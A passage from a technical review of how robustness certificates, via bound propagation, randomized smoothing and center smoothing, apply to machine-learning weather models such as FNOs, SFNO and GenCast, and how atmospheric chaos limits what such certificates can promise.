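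Baheri and Laguna Peralta also tried a faster version that replaces the wave calculation with a constant. It handled networks with up to 3,249 parameters, but its proofs apply only to the simplified network. They estimate that an FNO of practical size would produce matrices of at least 4,096 × 4,096, far beyond what Z3 can handle in this form.

### Changes between the grid points

A field such as temperature has a value everywhere, but a computer stores it only at grid points. In an example from Hsiang and colleagues, the input is a single wave along a line, stored at eight points. A second input adds a ripple that is zero at all eight points and rises to 0.2 between them. The stored values are identical, so a method that checks only grid points finds no difference between the inputs. But the operator in the example preserves the input's average, and the ripple raises that average by 0.1,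 so the true output is 0.1 higher everywhere.

A weather model in daily use receives only grid values, so it would produce the same forecast for two inputs that match at every grid point. A certificate computed on that grid is valid for the model's output at those points. It does not cover peaks between them or the same network run on a finer grid. How much this matters to a weather centre depends on the forecast it wants to certify.

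Hsiang and colleagues' method works with functions instead of lists of values. It divides the domain into small cells and bounds the field's value at one point in each cell and its slope throughout the cell. Together these bounds limit the field everywhere. Each Fourier layer computes an integral over the whole domain, which a computer approximates with a weighted sum. The method adds a proven bound on the approximation error. For smooth functions, this error shrinks exponentially as the number of sample points grows.

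Hsiang and colleagues developed IBP and CROWN in this form and tested them on small FNOs for four equations. They let the input change by up to 0.001 in either direction at every point, around smooth inputs with values of about 1. The table gives the width of the certified range at the worst location and the largest difference in output they found by trying 4,096 input changes.

| Equation | Fourier layers | Certified width | Sampled width | Ratio | Time | Memory |
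|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 1 | 0.00047 | 0.000096 | 4.89 | 31 minutes | 18.7 GiB |
| Helmholtz | 1 | 0.137 | 0.0997 | 1.37 | 4 minutes | 9.1 GiB |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2 | 0.00046 | 0.000062 | 7.54 | 10 seconds | 148 GiB |
| Burgers | 2 | 0.025 | 0.0051 | 4.86 | 2 minutes | 126 GiB |

These are certificates against input perturbations for models that turn one field into another. The true worst case lies between the sampled and certified widths, so the bounds may be tighter than the ratios suggest. The time and memory figures are less certain than the ratios. In a second comparison, Hsiang and colleagues report almost the same widths for the last two networks, but only 3 seconds and 19 GiB for the first of them and 64 seconds and 146 GiB for the second.

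The Helmholtz equation describes waves, and Hsiang and colleagues chose settings close to resonance, where a small push produces a large response. The certificate for this equation has the best ratio but by far the largest width. An input range of 0.002 leads to an output range of about 0.1, some 50 times as wide. The equation itself causes this amplification, so a better proof could not narrow the output range much.

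CROWN would have been too slow for the two-layer networks because it needs a separate backward pass for every output cell. Hsiang and colleagues instead split the effect of an input change into a linear response, which is the effect the change would have if the network were linear around the original input, and a remainder, which they bounded with intervals. Positive and negative contributions to the linear response can cancel, as they do in CROWN. The researchers also described the field within each cell with a sloping surface instead of flat limits. For the two-dimensional Poisson equation, the certified width was 2,069 times the sampled width without either refinement, 1,416 times with the linear response alone, 651 times with the sloping surfaces alone, and 7.54 times with both.

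The same method can prove limits on the error of a solution when the input is fixed. For one network trained on the one-dimensional Poisson equation, the residual is at most 0.1105 and the error at the boundary is at most 0.0024. The error of the solution cannot exceed the boundary error plus one eighth of the residual, so it is at most 0.0162. The actual error was 0.0031. For the Helmholtz equation, the certified limit was 18, but the actual error was 0.0007. The limit on the residual was tight in both cases, but near resonance a small residual is compatible with a very large error, so the certified limit has to be large enough to cover that possibility.

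### The California certificate

The largest model Hsiang and colleagues certified is a version of SFNO, the spherical relative of the FNO, from Nvidia's Earth2Studio software. It has 572.5 million parameters in 8 layers and forecasts 73 atmospheric variables six hours ahead on a quarter-degree grid. The input was the state of the atmosphere at 18:00 UTC on 15 July 2023, taken from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The forecast was for 5 p.m. California time that day. The certificate concerns the highest temperature two metres above the ground in a rectangle containing California and Nevada.

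The proof places the maximum of the certified forecast between about 47.200 °C and the proven limit of 47.240 °C, an interval 0.0396 °C wide. The highest sampled value, 47.194 °C, is slightly below this interval. The peak may lie between the sampled points, or the input used for the proof may differ slightly from the original grid values. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU, so it would finish before the six-hour forecast expires.

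The result adds little for a forecaster. An ordinary run already gives the temperature at every grid point, and the proof shows that no point between them is more than 0.046 °C warmer than the highest sampled value. The result is important technically because it carries a guaranteed bound through a network almost 200,000 times as large as the Burgers network that Eiras and colleagues certified.

A fixed-input certificate does not account for errors or tampering in the analysis. It also covers only the model's forecast, so a proof that the forecast for Death Valley stays below 50 °C on a given afternoon would still hold if a thermometer there read 50 °C.

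The certificate applies to a smoothed version of the input a forecaster would use. ERA5 provides values only at grid points, but the method needs an input that is defined everywhere, so Hsiang and colleagues represented each field as a sum of smooth waves on the sphere. The shortest wave is about 170 km long, and the sum has 57,600 coefficients per variable, compared with just over a million grid points. This leaves out finer detail, such as the contrast between a hot valley and the mountains beside it. The certificate also covers only a single six-hour step and assumes exact arithmetic.

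The most similar work is *GeoCert* (2026), a method for certified forecasting of time series. Its theorem limits how far a forecast can violate stated constraints when noise is present, and tests with 20% added noise found no violations. The theorem does not limit how much the forecast changes, because a forecast can change a great deal and still satisfy the constraints. *GeoCert* also does not appear to cover a global weather model. The California result therefore seems to be the only published certificate for such a model, although another could easily have gone unnoticed in such a new field.

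### Why the proof does not extend to changed inputs

Hsiang and colleagues used IBP for the California certificate, even though its intervals grow quickly with depth. This worked because the input was fixed, so the intervals start with zero width and only numerical integration error widens them. The user can make that error as small as the available computing power allows. In a test on a small two-layer network, the final width was about 10⁻¹⁸⁷, which would remain negligible even if it grew a billionfold at each of eight layers.

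The user cannot shrink an input change in the same way, because an attacker or an ordinary analysis error sets its size. Because the bounds loosen exponentially with depth, Hsiang and colleagues do not certify changed inputs, either for SFNO or over repeated steps of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test problem for chaos.

In their small networks, ordinary IBP on the training grid gave a certified width for the Poisson equation that was 55 times the sampled width with one layer and 3,436 times with two. With ordinary CROWN, the ratio rose from 4 to 451. Some of this increase probably comes from the move from one dimension to two. But if each further layer multiplied the IBP ratio by the same factor of 63, eight layers would bring it to about 2 × 10¹⁴, and the certificate would be too loose to rule out any temperature.

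CROWN would give tighter bounds than IBP, but it needs limits on the input to every nonlinear unit before it can draw the lines that bound the unit's output. SFNO has about 3 billion such units, if each of its 8 layers has 384 at each of a million grid points. Using IBP to compute those limits would make the final bounds looser again, and using CROWN would require a backward pass for each unit. The SFNO in the 7,424-member ensemble took about 1.5 seconds of GPU time per six-hour step. If a backward pass took about as long, the whole calculation for one input and one six-hour step would take on the order of a century on one GPU, or a month or two on a thousand. The resulting bounds might still be too loose to use.

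The split into a linear response and a remainder may be more promising. For a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature in Easton, one backward pass gives the linear response to all the inputs at once. The remainder is harder to bound. SFNO uses smooth nonlinear steps instead of ReLUs, so its remainder shrinks with the square of the input change, and a small enough change can always be certified. If the proven limit on the remainder were a billion °C times the square of the change per value, measured in background-error units, a change of 0.00001 units would add at most 0.1 °C to the linear response. The GenCast attack, even on the smaller reading of its cap, used changes of 0.0025 units, for which the limit would be 6,250 °C. Nobody appears to have calculated the real figure for SFNO or any other weather model.

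Longer forecasts make the problem harder. SFNO needs eight steps, or 64 layers, to reach the two-day lead time used in the attacks on GenCast. GenCast needs only four steps, but each step runs the network 40 times, so a proof would have to go through 160 copies of the network in succession.

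## What can be guaranteed when the forecast is a distribution?

GenCast is a diffusion model, a network that produces a sample by gradually removing noise from a random field. In the version Price and colleagues describe, the sample is the change in the weather over the next 12 hours, with each variable scaled to a typical size of 1. The sampler starts from pure noise with a standard deviation of 80. At each step, the network takes the noisy field, the noise level and the two latest weather states, and estimates the field without noise. The sampler then moves the field towards that estimate until it reaches the next lower noise level. In the earlier steps it also adds some fresh noise. After 20 steps no noise is left, and the sampler adds the change to the latest state to get the forecast. For rainfall, the network generates the amount itself instead of the change.

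Every denoising step except the last calls the network twice, so each 12-hour forecast takes 39 calls, though Imgrund and colleagues give 40. A two-day rollout takes 156 calls, and a 15-day rollout 1,170.

Each call goes through 16 transformer blocks, so a proof for two days would have to cover about 2,500 blocks. Bounds loosen with depth even in much shallower networks. If each call made the intervals only 10% wider than necessary, they would be about 3 million times too wide after two days and 10⁴⁸ times too wide after 15. The random noise is another obstacle. It follows a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so no finite interval contains every possible starting field.

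### Four things to certify

The seed is the number that determines all the random noise in a run. With the seed fixed, GenCast is an ordinary deterministic function, and a certificate can bound how much that run's forecast changes when the analysis changes slightly. A forecaster studying a run that brings a cyclone ashore might ask whether it would still come ashore if the analysis were slightly different. The forecaster would learn little about the chance of landfall from the answer, because runs with other seeds may respond differently.

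An emergency manager usually needs the probability of an event. Price and colleagues describe a standard rule that the manager should prepare whenever this probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. In their example, putting relief supplies in place before a heat wave costs one twentieth of the loss, so the manager should act at any probability above 5%. The manager would ask whether a small change to the analysis could move the probability across that threshold.

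An electricity company might plan for the temperature that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. The company would want to know how many degrees this quantile could move.

A weather service has many users with different thresholds, so it may want to limit the change in the whole distribution. A common measure of this change is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the members of one ensemble would have to move to reproduce the other. Suppose three members forecast 28, 29 and 31 °C, and after a change to the analysis they forecast 29, 29 and 34 °C. If we pair the two sets of forecasts in order of temperature, the members move by 1, 0 and 3 °C, so the distance is about 1.3 °C.

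A small Wasserstein distance guarantees that the mean changes little, and so does the expected cost for any user whose costs rise gradually with temperature. But the probability of crossing a threshold can change a lot. If 20 of 100 ensemble members move from 29.99 to 30.01 °C, the distance is only 0.004 °C, while the probability of passing 30 °C rises by 20 percentage points. The distance can also stay small when the forecast gains a rare disaster, since one member in 100 moving from 30 to 50 °C adds only 0.2 °C.

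One advantage of distributions over single forecasts is that the correct distribution changes gradually with the input, while the most probable outcome can jump. Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023) make this point in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, which studies networks that generate possible causes of a noisy measurement. In weather forecasting, for example, a tiny change in the analysis might lower the chance that a cyclone passes east of an island from 51% to 49%, which would switch the most likely track to the other side while hardly changing the probabilities.

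### Why GenCast's own noise certifies nothing

Randomized smoothing works because the noisy inputs before and after an attack overlap. GenCast adds noise to the field that the sampler refines, but its network receives the two input weather states without added noise. If all members start from the same analysis, every member receives x before an attack and x + d after it, so GenCast's noise does not create the overlap that smoothing needs.

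Suppose the Easton model, with its internal noise of 1 °C, also adds 10 °C whenever a is above 0.01. An ensemble of 50 members looks normal at the original input, where a is 0. Raising a by 0.02 makes every member about 10 °C warmer, which the spread of the original ensemble would not have revealed.

Imgrund and colleagues found that GenCast's randomness makes harmful changes harder to find than in a deterministic model. They overcame this by refining each change over 50 rounds, so the attacks succeeded even against the ensemble median.

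Price and colleagues started their ensemble members from slightly different analyses, but this does not provide the missing overlap either. The differences came from an archive with only ten members, so an ensemble of 50 reuses the same few starting states. An attack shifts these to a few other states, and the original and shifted sets may have none in common.

More input noise may also make GenCast less accurate. Price and colleagues added smooth random patterns to five of the input variables, at amplitudes from 3% to 30% of the typical six-hour change. The patterns helped GraphCast at longer lead times but made GenCast's forecasts worse at all but the smallest amplitudes. They also compared patterns of different widths, and the narrowest, about 30 km, gave significantly worse results than the others. This suggests that independent noise at every grid point would also reduce accuracy, although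 retraining with noise might help.

### Adding noise to the input as well

The smoothing bound holds for a random model if every run gets its own seed and fresh noise on its weather states. The proof treats the seed as an extra input that the attacker cannot change, so an event is a set of combinations of noisy input and seed. The attack changes the likelihood of each combination by a factor that depends only on the noisy input, because the seed has the same distribution with or without the attack. The rest of the proof is the same as for a deterministic model. The seed and the input noise must be independent, and the attacker must not be able to predict either. One run per noisy input is enough, so a random model needs no more runs than a deterministic one.

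The table applies this to the original Easton model, without the extra 10 °C, for input noise of 0.1 and changes of up to 0.1. The first row is for a seed whose internal noise is zero. The last three rows include both the input noise and the internal noise of 1 °C.

| Quantity | Value before the change | True range after it | Certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, median over input noise | 29.4 °C | 28.9 to 29.9 °C | 28.9 to 29.9 °C |
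| Probability of passing 30 °C | 30% | 16 to 46% | 6 to 68% |
| Temperature with a 10% chance of being exceeded | 30.8 °C | 30.3 to 31.3 °C | 29.7 to 32.0 °C |
| Wasserstein distance from the original forecast | 0 °C | up to 0.5 °C | up to 1.1 °C |

The certificate is exact for the fixed seed but at least twice as wide as necessary for the other quantities. The proof uses only the total spread of the forecasts, 1.12 °C, so it has to allow for all of that spread coming from the input. The input noise alone produces a spread of only 0.5 °C. The more a model's internal noise contributes to the spread, the looser these certificates become.

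A centre could get a tighter limit by running a small ensemble for each noisy input and publishing the median of the event's probabilities across the ensembles. The median certificate of Chiang and colleagues applies to this number as to any other output. If the ensembles were large enough to give exact probabilities, Easton's median would be 27% and the certified range 14 to 46%, which is also the true range. Ensembles of 50 would widen the certified range by a percentage point or two. At least forty noisy inputs are needed for 99.9% confidence in a limit for this size of change. Running 50 forecasts for each would take 2,000 forecasts, and estimating the limits from so few inputs would widen the range further.

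The emergency manager's 5% threshold makes certification harder. An event with a probability of 0.1% under the noise cannot become more likely than not until the input change exceeds 3.09s, but it might pass 5% at 1.45s. On the smaller reading of the GenCast attack, where the change has a norm of 7.9 units, protecting the manager from a false alarm would take noise of 5.5 background-error units on every value, compared with 2.6 for a 50% threshold.

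### Certificates for time-series forecasts

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, applied this kind of smoothing to models that forecast sales, traffic and similar series. Each run adds noise to the past values and then draws one random forecast. Let G(y) be the probability that the smoothed forecast for one future time is at most y. Yoon and colleagues proved that, for very small input changes, the Wasserstein distance per unit of L2 change is at most

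(1/s) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(y))) dy,

where φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecasts are normally distributed, the integral equals their standard deviation. For Easton the limit is therefore 1.12 / 0.1, or about 11 °C per unit, which agrees with the 1.1 °C in the table for a change of 0.1.

The integral is finite only if extreme forecasts are rare enough. Yoon and colleagues show that it is finite if the model's mean and variance stay within fixed limits for every input. Even then, as with the mean, sampling can miss rare extremes. Suppose 3,000 noisy runs for Easton all give temperatures between 25 and 34 °C. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of all possible runs fall outside that range. After a change of size s, up to 1.8% could fall outside it. If all of those gave −90 °C, the lower limit used earlier for Easton, they would add about 2 °C to the distance.

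Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a network that forecasts one series at a time, over 14 to 30 steps. The data included exchange rates, road traffic and electricity use. In most cases smoothing reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks, though it sometimes slightly increased the error under weak ones. Training with noise generally helped more, and combining the two often worked best against strong attacks. Noise training also tended to improve accuracy when there was no attack, which surprised the researchers and is mildly encouraging for weather models. The results are measured errors of point forecasts, not certified limits, so they do not show how tight the theorem's limits are in practice.

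In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues tested a single new observation with a value between one tenth and ten times the true value. When the distortion was large, adding noise to the observation and to the forecasts that the model fed back to itself often kept the new forecast closer to the previous one. Weather centres have a similar problem every few hours, when new observations arrive and the forecast should not jump without good reason. But the theorem covers only the newly added values, not changes to earlier ones.

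The main theorem covers each future time separately. A user may care about a combination, such as high temperatures and weak winds on the same afternoon, when demand for electricity is high and wind farms produce little. Separate bounds on temperature and wind do not give a tight bound on the probability of both. But the bound for a yes/no event covers the combination directly if the user counts the noisy runs in which both occur. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) defines smoothing for several series together in a related way, using the probability that every value in a forecast stays below its own threshold.

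### Center smoothing for whole maps

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extends the idea of a median to outputs such as images, sets and distributions. The user chooses a measure of distance between outputs and runs the model many times with noise added to the input. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the results.

Suppose that, after any permitted change to the input, a ball of radius R around the original centre still contains more than half of the results. The new centre is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them, so that ball has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share at least one result, which is within R of both centres. The certificate therefore guarantees that the centres are at most 2R apart. For a change of size s, the smoothing bound requires the ball around the original centre to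 contain about 84% of the original results.

Finding the exact centre is often too slow, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the result with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit from 2R to 3R. For weather, the published map would then be a real model run, which avoids the blur of an average.

By default, Kumar and Goldstein use 10,000 runs to choose the centre and a million to certify it, for an overall confidence of 99%. For a face detector, they used 5,000 runs and 10,000 runs respectively. With changes of up to 0.5 in L2 norm and noise half as large as the change, the typical certificate guaranteed that the box around the face would overlap the original box by at least 80%.

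They also certified BigGAN, a network that generates images of 128 × 128 pixels, or about 49,000 output values, from 128 random numbers. Certifying each image against changes of 0.01 to 0.05 in those random numbers took about three minutes on one GPU. For a weather model, this would be like protecting against a different seed, not against a tampered analysis. The result does show that the method can handle a large output, because the proof uses only the distances between outputs.

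A full weather map could still be a poor choice of output. After 15 days, noisy runs may look like unrelated weather. If any two of them differ by about 5 °C on average over the globe, R is also about 5 °C, and the certificate allows a change of about 15 °C, three times the difference between any two runs.

The output could instead be a whole ensemble. Kumar and Goldstein suggest comparing distributions with the Wasserstein (earth-mover) distance. For Easton, with very large ensembles and a change of size s, center smoothing would limit this distance to 1.4 °C with an exact centre and 2.1 °C with the approximate one. Both limits are looser than the 1.1 °C in the table, and much looser than the true limit of 0.5 °C. Center smoothing is therefore more useful for outputs that have no natural order than for a single temperature.

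### Stability theorems for generative models

Altekrüger and colleagues use a bound that holds for every fixed seed to bound the change in the whole distribution. They pair each run on the original input with the run on the changed input that has the same seed. If no pair can differ by more than L times the size of the input change, the average difference cannot exceed that amount, and so neither can the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions. This is much simpler than smoothing and needs no input noise, but proving a value of L for a real network is difficult. Altekrüger and colleagues note that for normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, even a smooth network may have no finite L that holds for every seed.

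Their main theorem limits the distance between the generated distribution and the correct one for a single measurement. The limit is proportional to ε^(1/(n+1)), where ε is the average error over all measurements and n is the number of measured values. With n at 10 million, halving the limit would mean dividing the average error by a number with about 3 million digits. The limit is also weaker for rare measurements, such as those a record-breaking storm would produce.

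*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) applies the same-seed argument to flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a learned velocity moves a field from noise to a finished image. Let k be the largest factor by which the velocity magnifies a difference between two fields, and c the corresponding factor for a change in the observation. Over a path of length 1, the finished images differ by at most c(eᵏ − 1)/k times the change in the observation. If c = 1, this factor is 1.7 for k = 1 but about 30 for k = 5. If every 12-hour step of a weather model magnified a change 30 times, four steps would magnify it about 800,000 times. According to the paper, no better limit follows from k and c alone, but a particular network may be far more stable, since velocities with the same k can push paths apart or pull them together.

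Work closer to physical prediction uses similar assumptions. *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (2026) derives stability for a random neural operator by assuming that the operator has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. *Improving Ensemble Filters with Flow Matching* (2026) assumes Wasserstein stability to analyse a method for updating an ensemble with new observations. Such theorems become certificates only when someone proves the constants for a trained network, and the constants must also be small enough to be useful.

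Other certificates for generative models protect different things. *Cert-LAS* (2026) guarantees that a hidden ownership mark in a text-to-image diffusion model survives changes to the model's parameters. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to generative models. It describes most existing defences for these models as empirical and earlier certificates as limited to a few simple cases.

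*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) derives a robustness certificate that covers a complete diffusion process. It treats every denoising step as a differentially private computation, with enough noise to obscure small differences in the input. Privacy theory has rules for adding up the information that leaks over many steps, and the total gives a robustness guarantee. The guarantee applies to an image classifier's label, not to a distribution.

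This approach is interesting for weather because it uses the noise inside the sampler, but GenCast's sampler would need changes before the approach could apply. With the settings Price and colleagues published, the last six of the 20 steps add no fresh noise but still take the exact weather states as input, and the sampler then adds the exact latest state to the result. A version that received the weather states only with noise added might be certifiable, but its accuracy is unknown.

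### Models that sample in one pass

Ensembles with noise in the parameters, like the one in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, do not need diffusion, so each member needs only one network call per time step. A two-day forecast in 12-hour steps takes four calls per member, compared with GenCast's 156. If each call took equally long, smoothing would take one thirty-ninth as long. The centre would still have to add noise to the input, because every member starts from the unperturbed analysis.

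Bound propagation would also have far fewer layers to cover. Once the random parameters are drawn, each member is an ordinary deterministic network, so a centre could try to prove limits for every member it publishes. Suppose it proves that, for every permitted change, 45 of 50 members stay below 30 °C and 2 stay above, but the bounds for the other 3 are too loose to decide. The ensemble's probability of passing 30 °C then stays between 4% and 10%. This guarantee has no statistical margin because it covers those 50 members, not the distribution they came from. It also holds if the attacker knows the random parameters. But it takes 50 separate proofs, each at least as hard as the input-perturbation certificate that Hsiang and colleagues did not attempt for SFNO. An emergency manager who acts at 5% would also need to know whether any of the three undecided members could pass 30 °C.

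## Does the chaos of the atmosphere limit what a certificate can promise?

Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere drift apart until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. An accurate model has to reproduce this divergence, so part of a forecast's sensitivity to its input is correct, and a better proof cannot remove it.

### How fast small errors grow

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) measured how a small difference in the starting state grows in GraphCast, using 20 pairs of forecasts. One forecast in each pair started from ERA5, and the other from the same state plus random noise in the heights of the pressure surfaces. The noise was about a quarter as large as a typical analysis error. The difference between the two forecasts shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from day 3 until the forecasts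 were unrelated. Earlier work had found the same doubling time in Pangu-Weather.

A small error that doubles every day grows fourfold in two days and about a thousandfold in ten. The growth eventually stops because unrelated states of the atmosphere differ by only a limited amount. Their average squared difference is twice the natural variance, so if Easton's summer temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C, the error levels off at about 5.7 °C. To keep the error below 1 °C, the growing part of the initial error must be smaller than 0.25 °C for a two-day forecast, 0.03 °C for a five-day forecast and 0.001 °C for a ten-day forecast.

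In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow even faster. They first grow rapidly in thunderstorms and then spread to larger weather systems, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. If errors doubled at a steady rate, each halving of the initial error would gain one more day of useful forecasts. Because smaller errors grow faster, each halving gains less than the one before, which leads to a limit traditionally put at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim cite newer simulations in which errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

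If a small change to the initial state doubled every day, the ten-day forecast would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1,000, which is large but finite. With an ideal butterfly effect, the magnification keeps rising as the initial change shrinks, so the atmosphere has no finite Lipschitz constant at long lead times.

### What stability costs in accuracy

The seasonal average is perfectly stable but useless as a forecast, and a milder version of this trade-off between stability and accuracy applies to other models. Suppose two starting states within the perturbation set D would lead to true temperatures that differ by g, and a certificate limits the difference between the model's two forecasts to e. The true difference g is at most e plus the sum of the model's two errors, so at least one of the errors must be (g − e)/2 or more.

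For example, a slight shift in a front might change Easton's afternoon temperature by 6 °C. If a certificate guarantees that this shift changes the forecast by no more than 1 °C, the forecast must be wrong by at least 2.5 °C either with the shift or without it.

Common scoring methods can hide this drawback. At very long lead times, a realistic forecast that is unrelated to the actual weather has a mean squared error of twice the natural variance, while the seasonal average has half that error. Training that minimises squared error therefore pushes a model towards the average, which also makes the model easier to certify. Vonich and Hakim used a measure that splits the error into missing information and added noise. The seasonal average gets a perfect score for noise, but its information score is the same as that of a forecast with no information.

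### Learned models and very small errors

Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks the rapid growth of very small errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, their 2026 follow-up, found the same in Aurora, GenCast, NeuralGCM and a version of FourCastNet. It repeated the test with initial errors of several sizes, the smallest a thousandth of the largest. In ICON, a physics-based model, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models, errors of every size grew at about the same rate. The two kinds of model behaved similarly for the largest errors.

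The paper traces the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network magnified tiny errors rapidly, somewhat as ICON does, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. Its extra sensitivity was also not clearly realistic, because differences at the smallest scales grew larger than is physically possible.

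An experiment with the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that couples 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones, gave a similar result. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had an error growth rate about one-eighth of the true rate. A network trained on all the variables at every time step had roughly the right growth rate, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about 7 times less accurate.

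A weaker response to tiny errors makes a model easier to certify, and these results suggest that it need not reduce accuracy. An analysis does not show individual thunderstorms, so a forecaster cannot know which of many possible small-scale states is the true one, and the best single forecast averages over these states. But an ensemble made by applying tiny input changes to such a model would be much too narrow, and a certificate would not reveal this.

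*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one, using 50 members each and a single start date in June 2021. For wind patterns about 4,000 km across and larger, the spread of the learned ensembles grew realistically. For patterns of about 400 km, ECMWF's spread had already levelled off at the start. GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 also began near that level, so the experiment could not show whether they magnify smaller errors. NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of ECMWF's variance at this scale and never reached ECMWF's level. Because the spread in learned ensembles comes from noise inside the model, these results are only indirect evidence of how sensitive the models are to their input.

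### How far a chosen change can improve a forecast

Vonich and Hakim also looked for changes to GraphCast's input that would improve its forecasts. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, used the gradient to adjust the input, and repeated this over longer and longer periods. An attack uses the same method to make a forecast worse. The method can improve a forecast only after the event, when the actual weather is known.

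The changes to the initial conditions were about as large as typical analysis errors, and they reduced the mean squared error of the ten-day forecast by 86% over 732 start times in 2020, and by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim also optimised 61 forecasts over 32 days, and some skill remained after 30 days.

This result sets a minimum tolerance for any certificate that covers such changes. An 86% reduction in squared error leaves √0.14, or 37%, of the typical error, so the improved forecasts must differ from the original ones by at least 63% of the original error. At ten days, such a certificate for GraphCast's whole forecast would need a tolerance at least that large.

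Part of this sensitivity comes from GraphCast rather than the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved inputs to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two input states and only some of its variables.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate errors in the input from errors in the model. They first kept the input fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights for each forecast. The number of values they could adjust was about 0.25% of the model's parameter count. The ten-day error fell by about as much as it had when they changed the input. A large improvement from changing the input therefore does not prove that the original input was wrong.

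They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The program kept a change to the input only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If a change helped only GraphCast, the program adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table shows how much the changed inputs alone reduced the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, averaged over ten days and 36 start dates.

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
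|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 79% | 14% |
| With the check | 31% | 21% |

With the check, GraphCast lost more than half of its improvement while Pangu-Weather gained, which suggests that much of GraphCast's response to the unchecked changes was specific to that model. The exact share is uncertain because the check also stopped the search early on most dates and can miss errors that both models learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their earlier 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit of predictability, because of overfitting to individual forecasts.

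Physics-based models have a similar problem. Vonich and Hakim describe 2005 work in which Isaksen and colleagues changed the inputs to such a model to reduce its 48-hour error. The changes reduced that error but often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse, so they could not simply be corrections to the analysis.

### Too little response and too much in the same model

A model can respond too weakly to natural errors and too strongly to deliberately chosen ones because its sensitivity depends on the pattern of the change in its input. In the toy model, *a* is a change in moisture and *b* is an imbalance between wind and pressure that the real atmosphere quickly removes. The model's forecast for Easton is 29.4 + 3a − 4b °C. Suppose the true temperature is 29.4 + 8a °C.

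Natural errors in a good analysis contain little of *b*, because data assimilation keeps wind and pressure close to balance. An ensemble started from such errors has only three eighths of the correct spread. An attacker would use *b*, which moves the forecast by 4 °C per unit when it should have no effect.

For changes within the disc of radius 0.1, the model's forecast moves by up to 0.5 °C and the true temperature by up to 0.8 °C, and the gap between the two responses is up to 0.64 °C. A model with the correct formula has a tolerance of 0.8 °C and no gap, while one that always forecasts 29.4 °C has a tolerance of zero and a gap of 0.8 °C. A centre that chose among these three models by smallest tolerance would therefore pick the one with the largest gap.

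Real models are also much more sensitive to some patterns of input change than to others. GraphCast removes small-scale noise in its first step, and the noise hardly affects the forecast. The optimised inputs therefore tended to collect it, and Vonich and Hakim had to add a penalty to keep it out. In GenCast, however, changes far smaller than the background error were enough to produce false storms.

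Those false storms do not by themselves prove that GenCast is more sensitive than the atmosphere. On the smaller reading of the attack's cap, the changes had a combined L2 norm of 7.9 background-error units, which ordinary growth would raise to about 32 over two days. If all of that were concentrated in one temperature value, whose background-error unit is 0.8 °C, the value would change by about 25 °C. The real atmosphere is unlikely to concentrate changes from the whole globe like this in two days. Running the altered analyses through a physics-based model would help determine whether GenCast is more sensitive, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

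### Certifying the gap instead of the forecast

The toy example suggests a better target than stability. Let f be the model and g the true system. The proof would have to show that

|[f(x + d) − f(x)] − [g(x + d) − g(x)]| ≤ e for every d in D.

This limits how much the model's error can change when the input changes. If the error at x is at most 1 °C and e is 0.5 °C, the error stays below 1.5 °C for every input in the set.

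*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) applies this idea to networks that imitate a numerical solver. Its attack runs the solver again on every changed input and looks for the input where the network and the solver disagree most, whereas most attacks on regression models compare the new output with the old output or with the correct answer for the old input. In one example with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, the attack raised the measured disagreement from 34.82 to 263.9. Sun also trained networks on the inputs the attack found, and reports that they became more accurate and more robust.

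*StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same goal without a solver. During training, it penalises changes in the equation's residual when the input changes. A network that follows the equation can respond strongly to the input without a penalty, because its residual stays small. In tests on the Helmholtz equation, Huang, Ma and colleagues separated the network's sensitivity from the equation's own amplification. They do not claim to provide a certificate.

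Weather forecasting has no fast, exact reference to use in place of the solver. The atmosphere runs only once from each starting state, so nobody can observe what a slightly different state would have produced. A physics-based model can run from both states, but it is slow and has errors. The residual method also fails because there is no closed-form equation.

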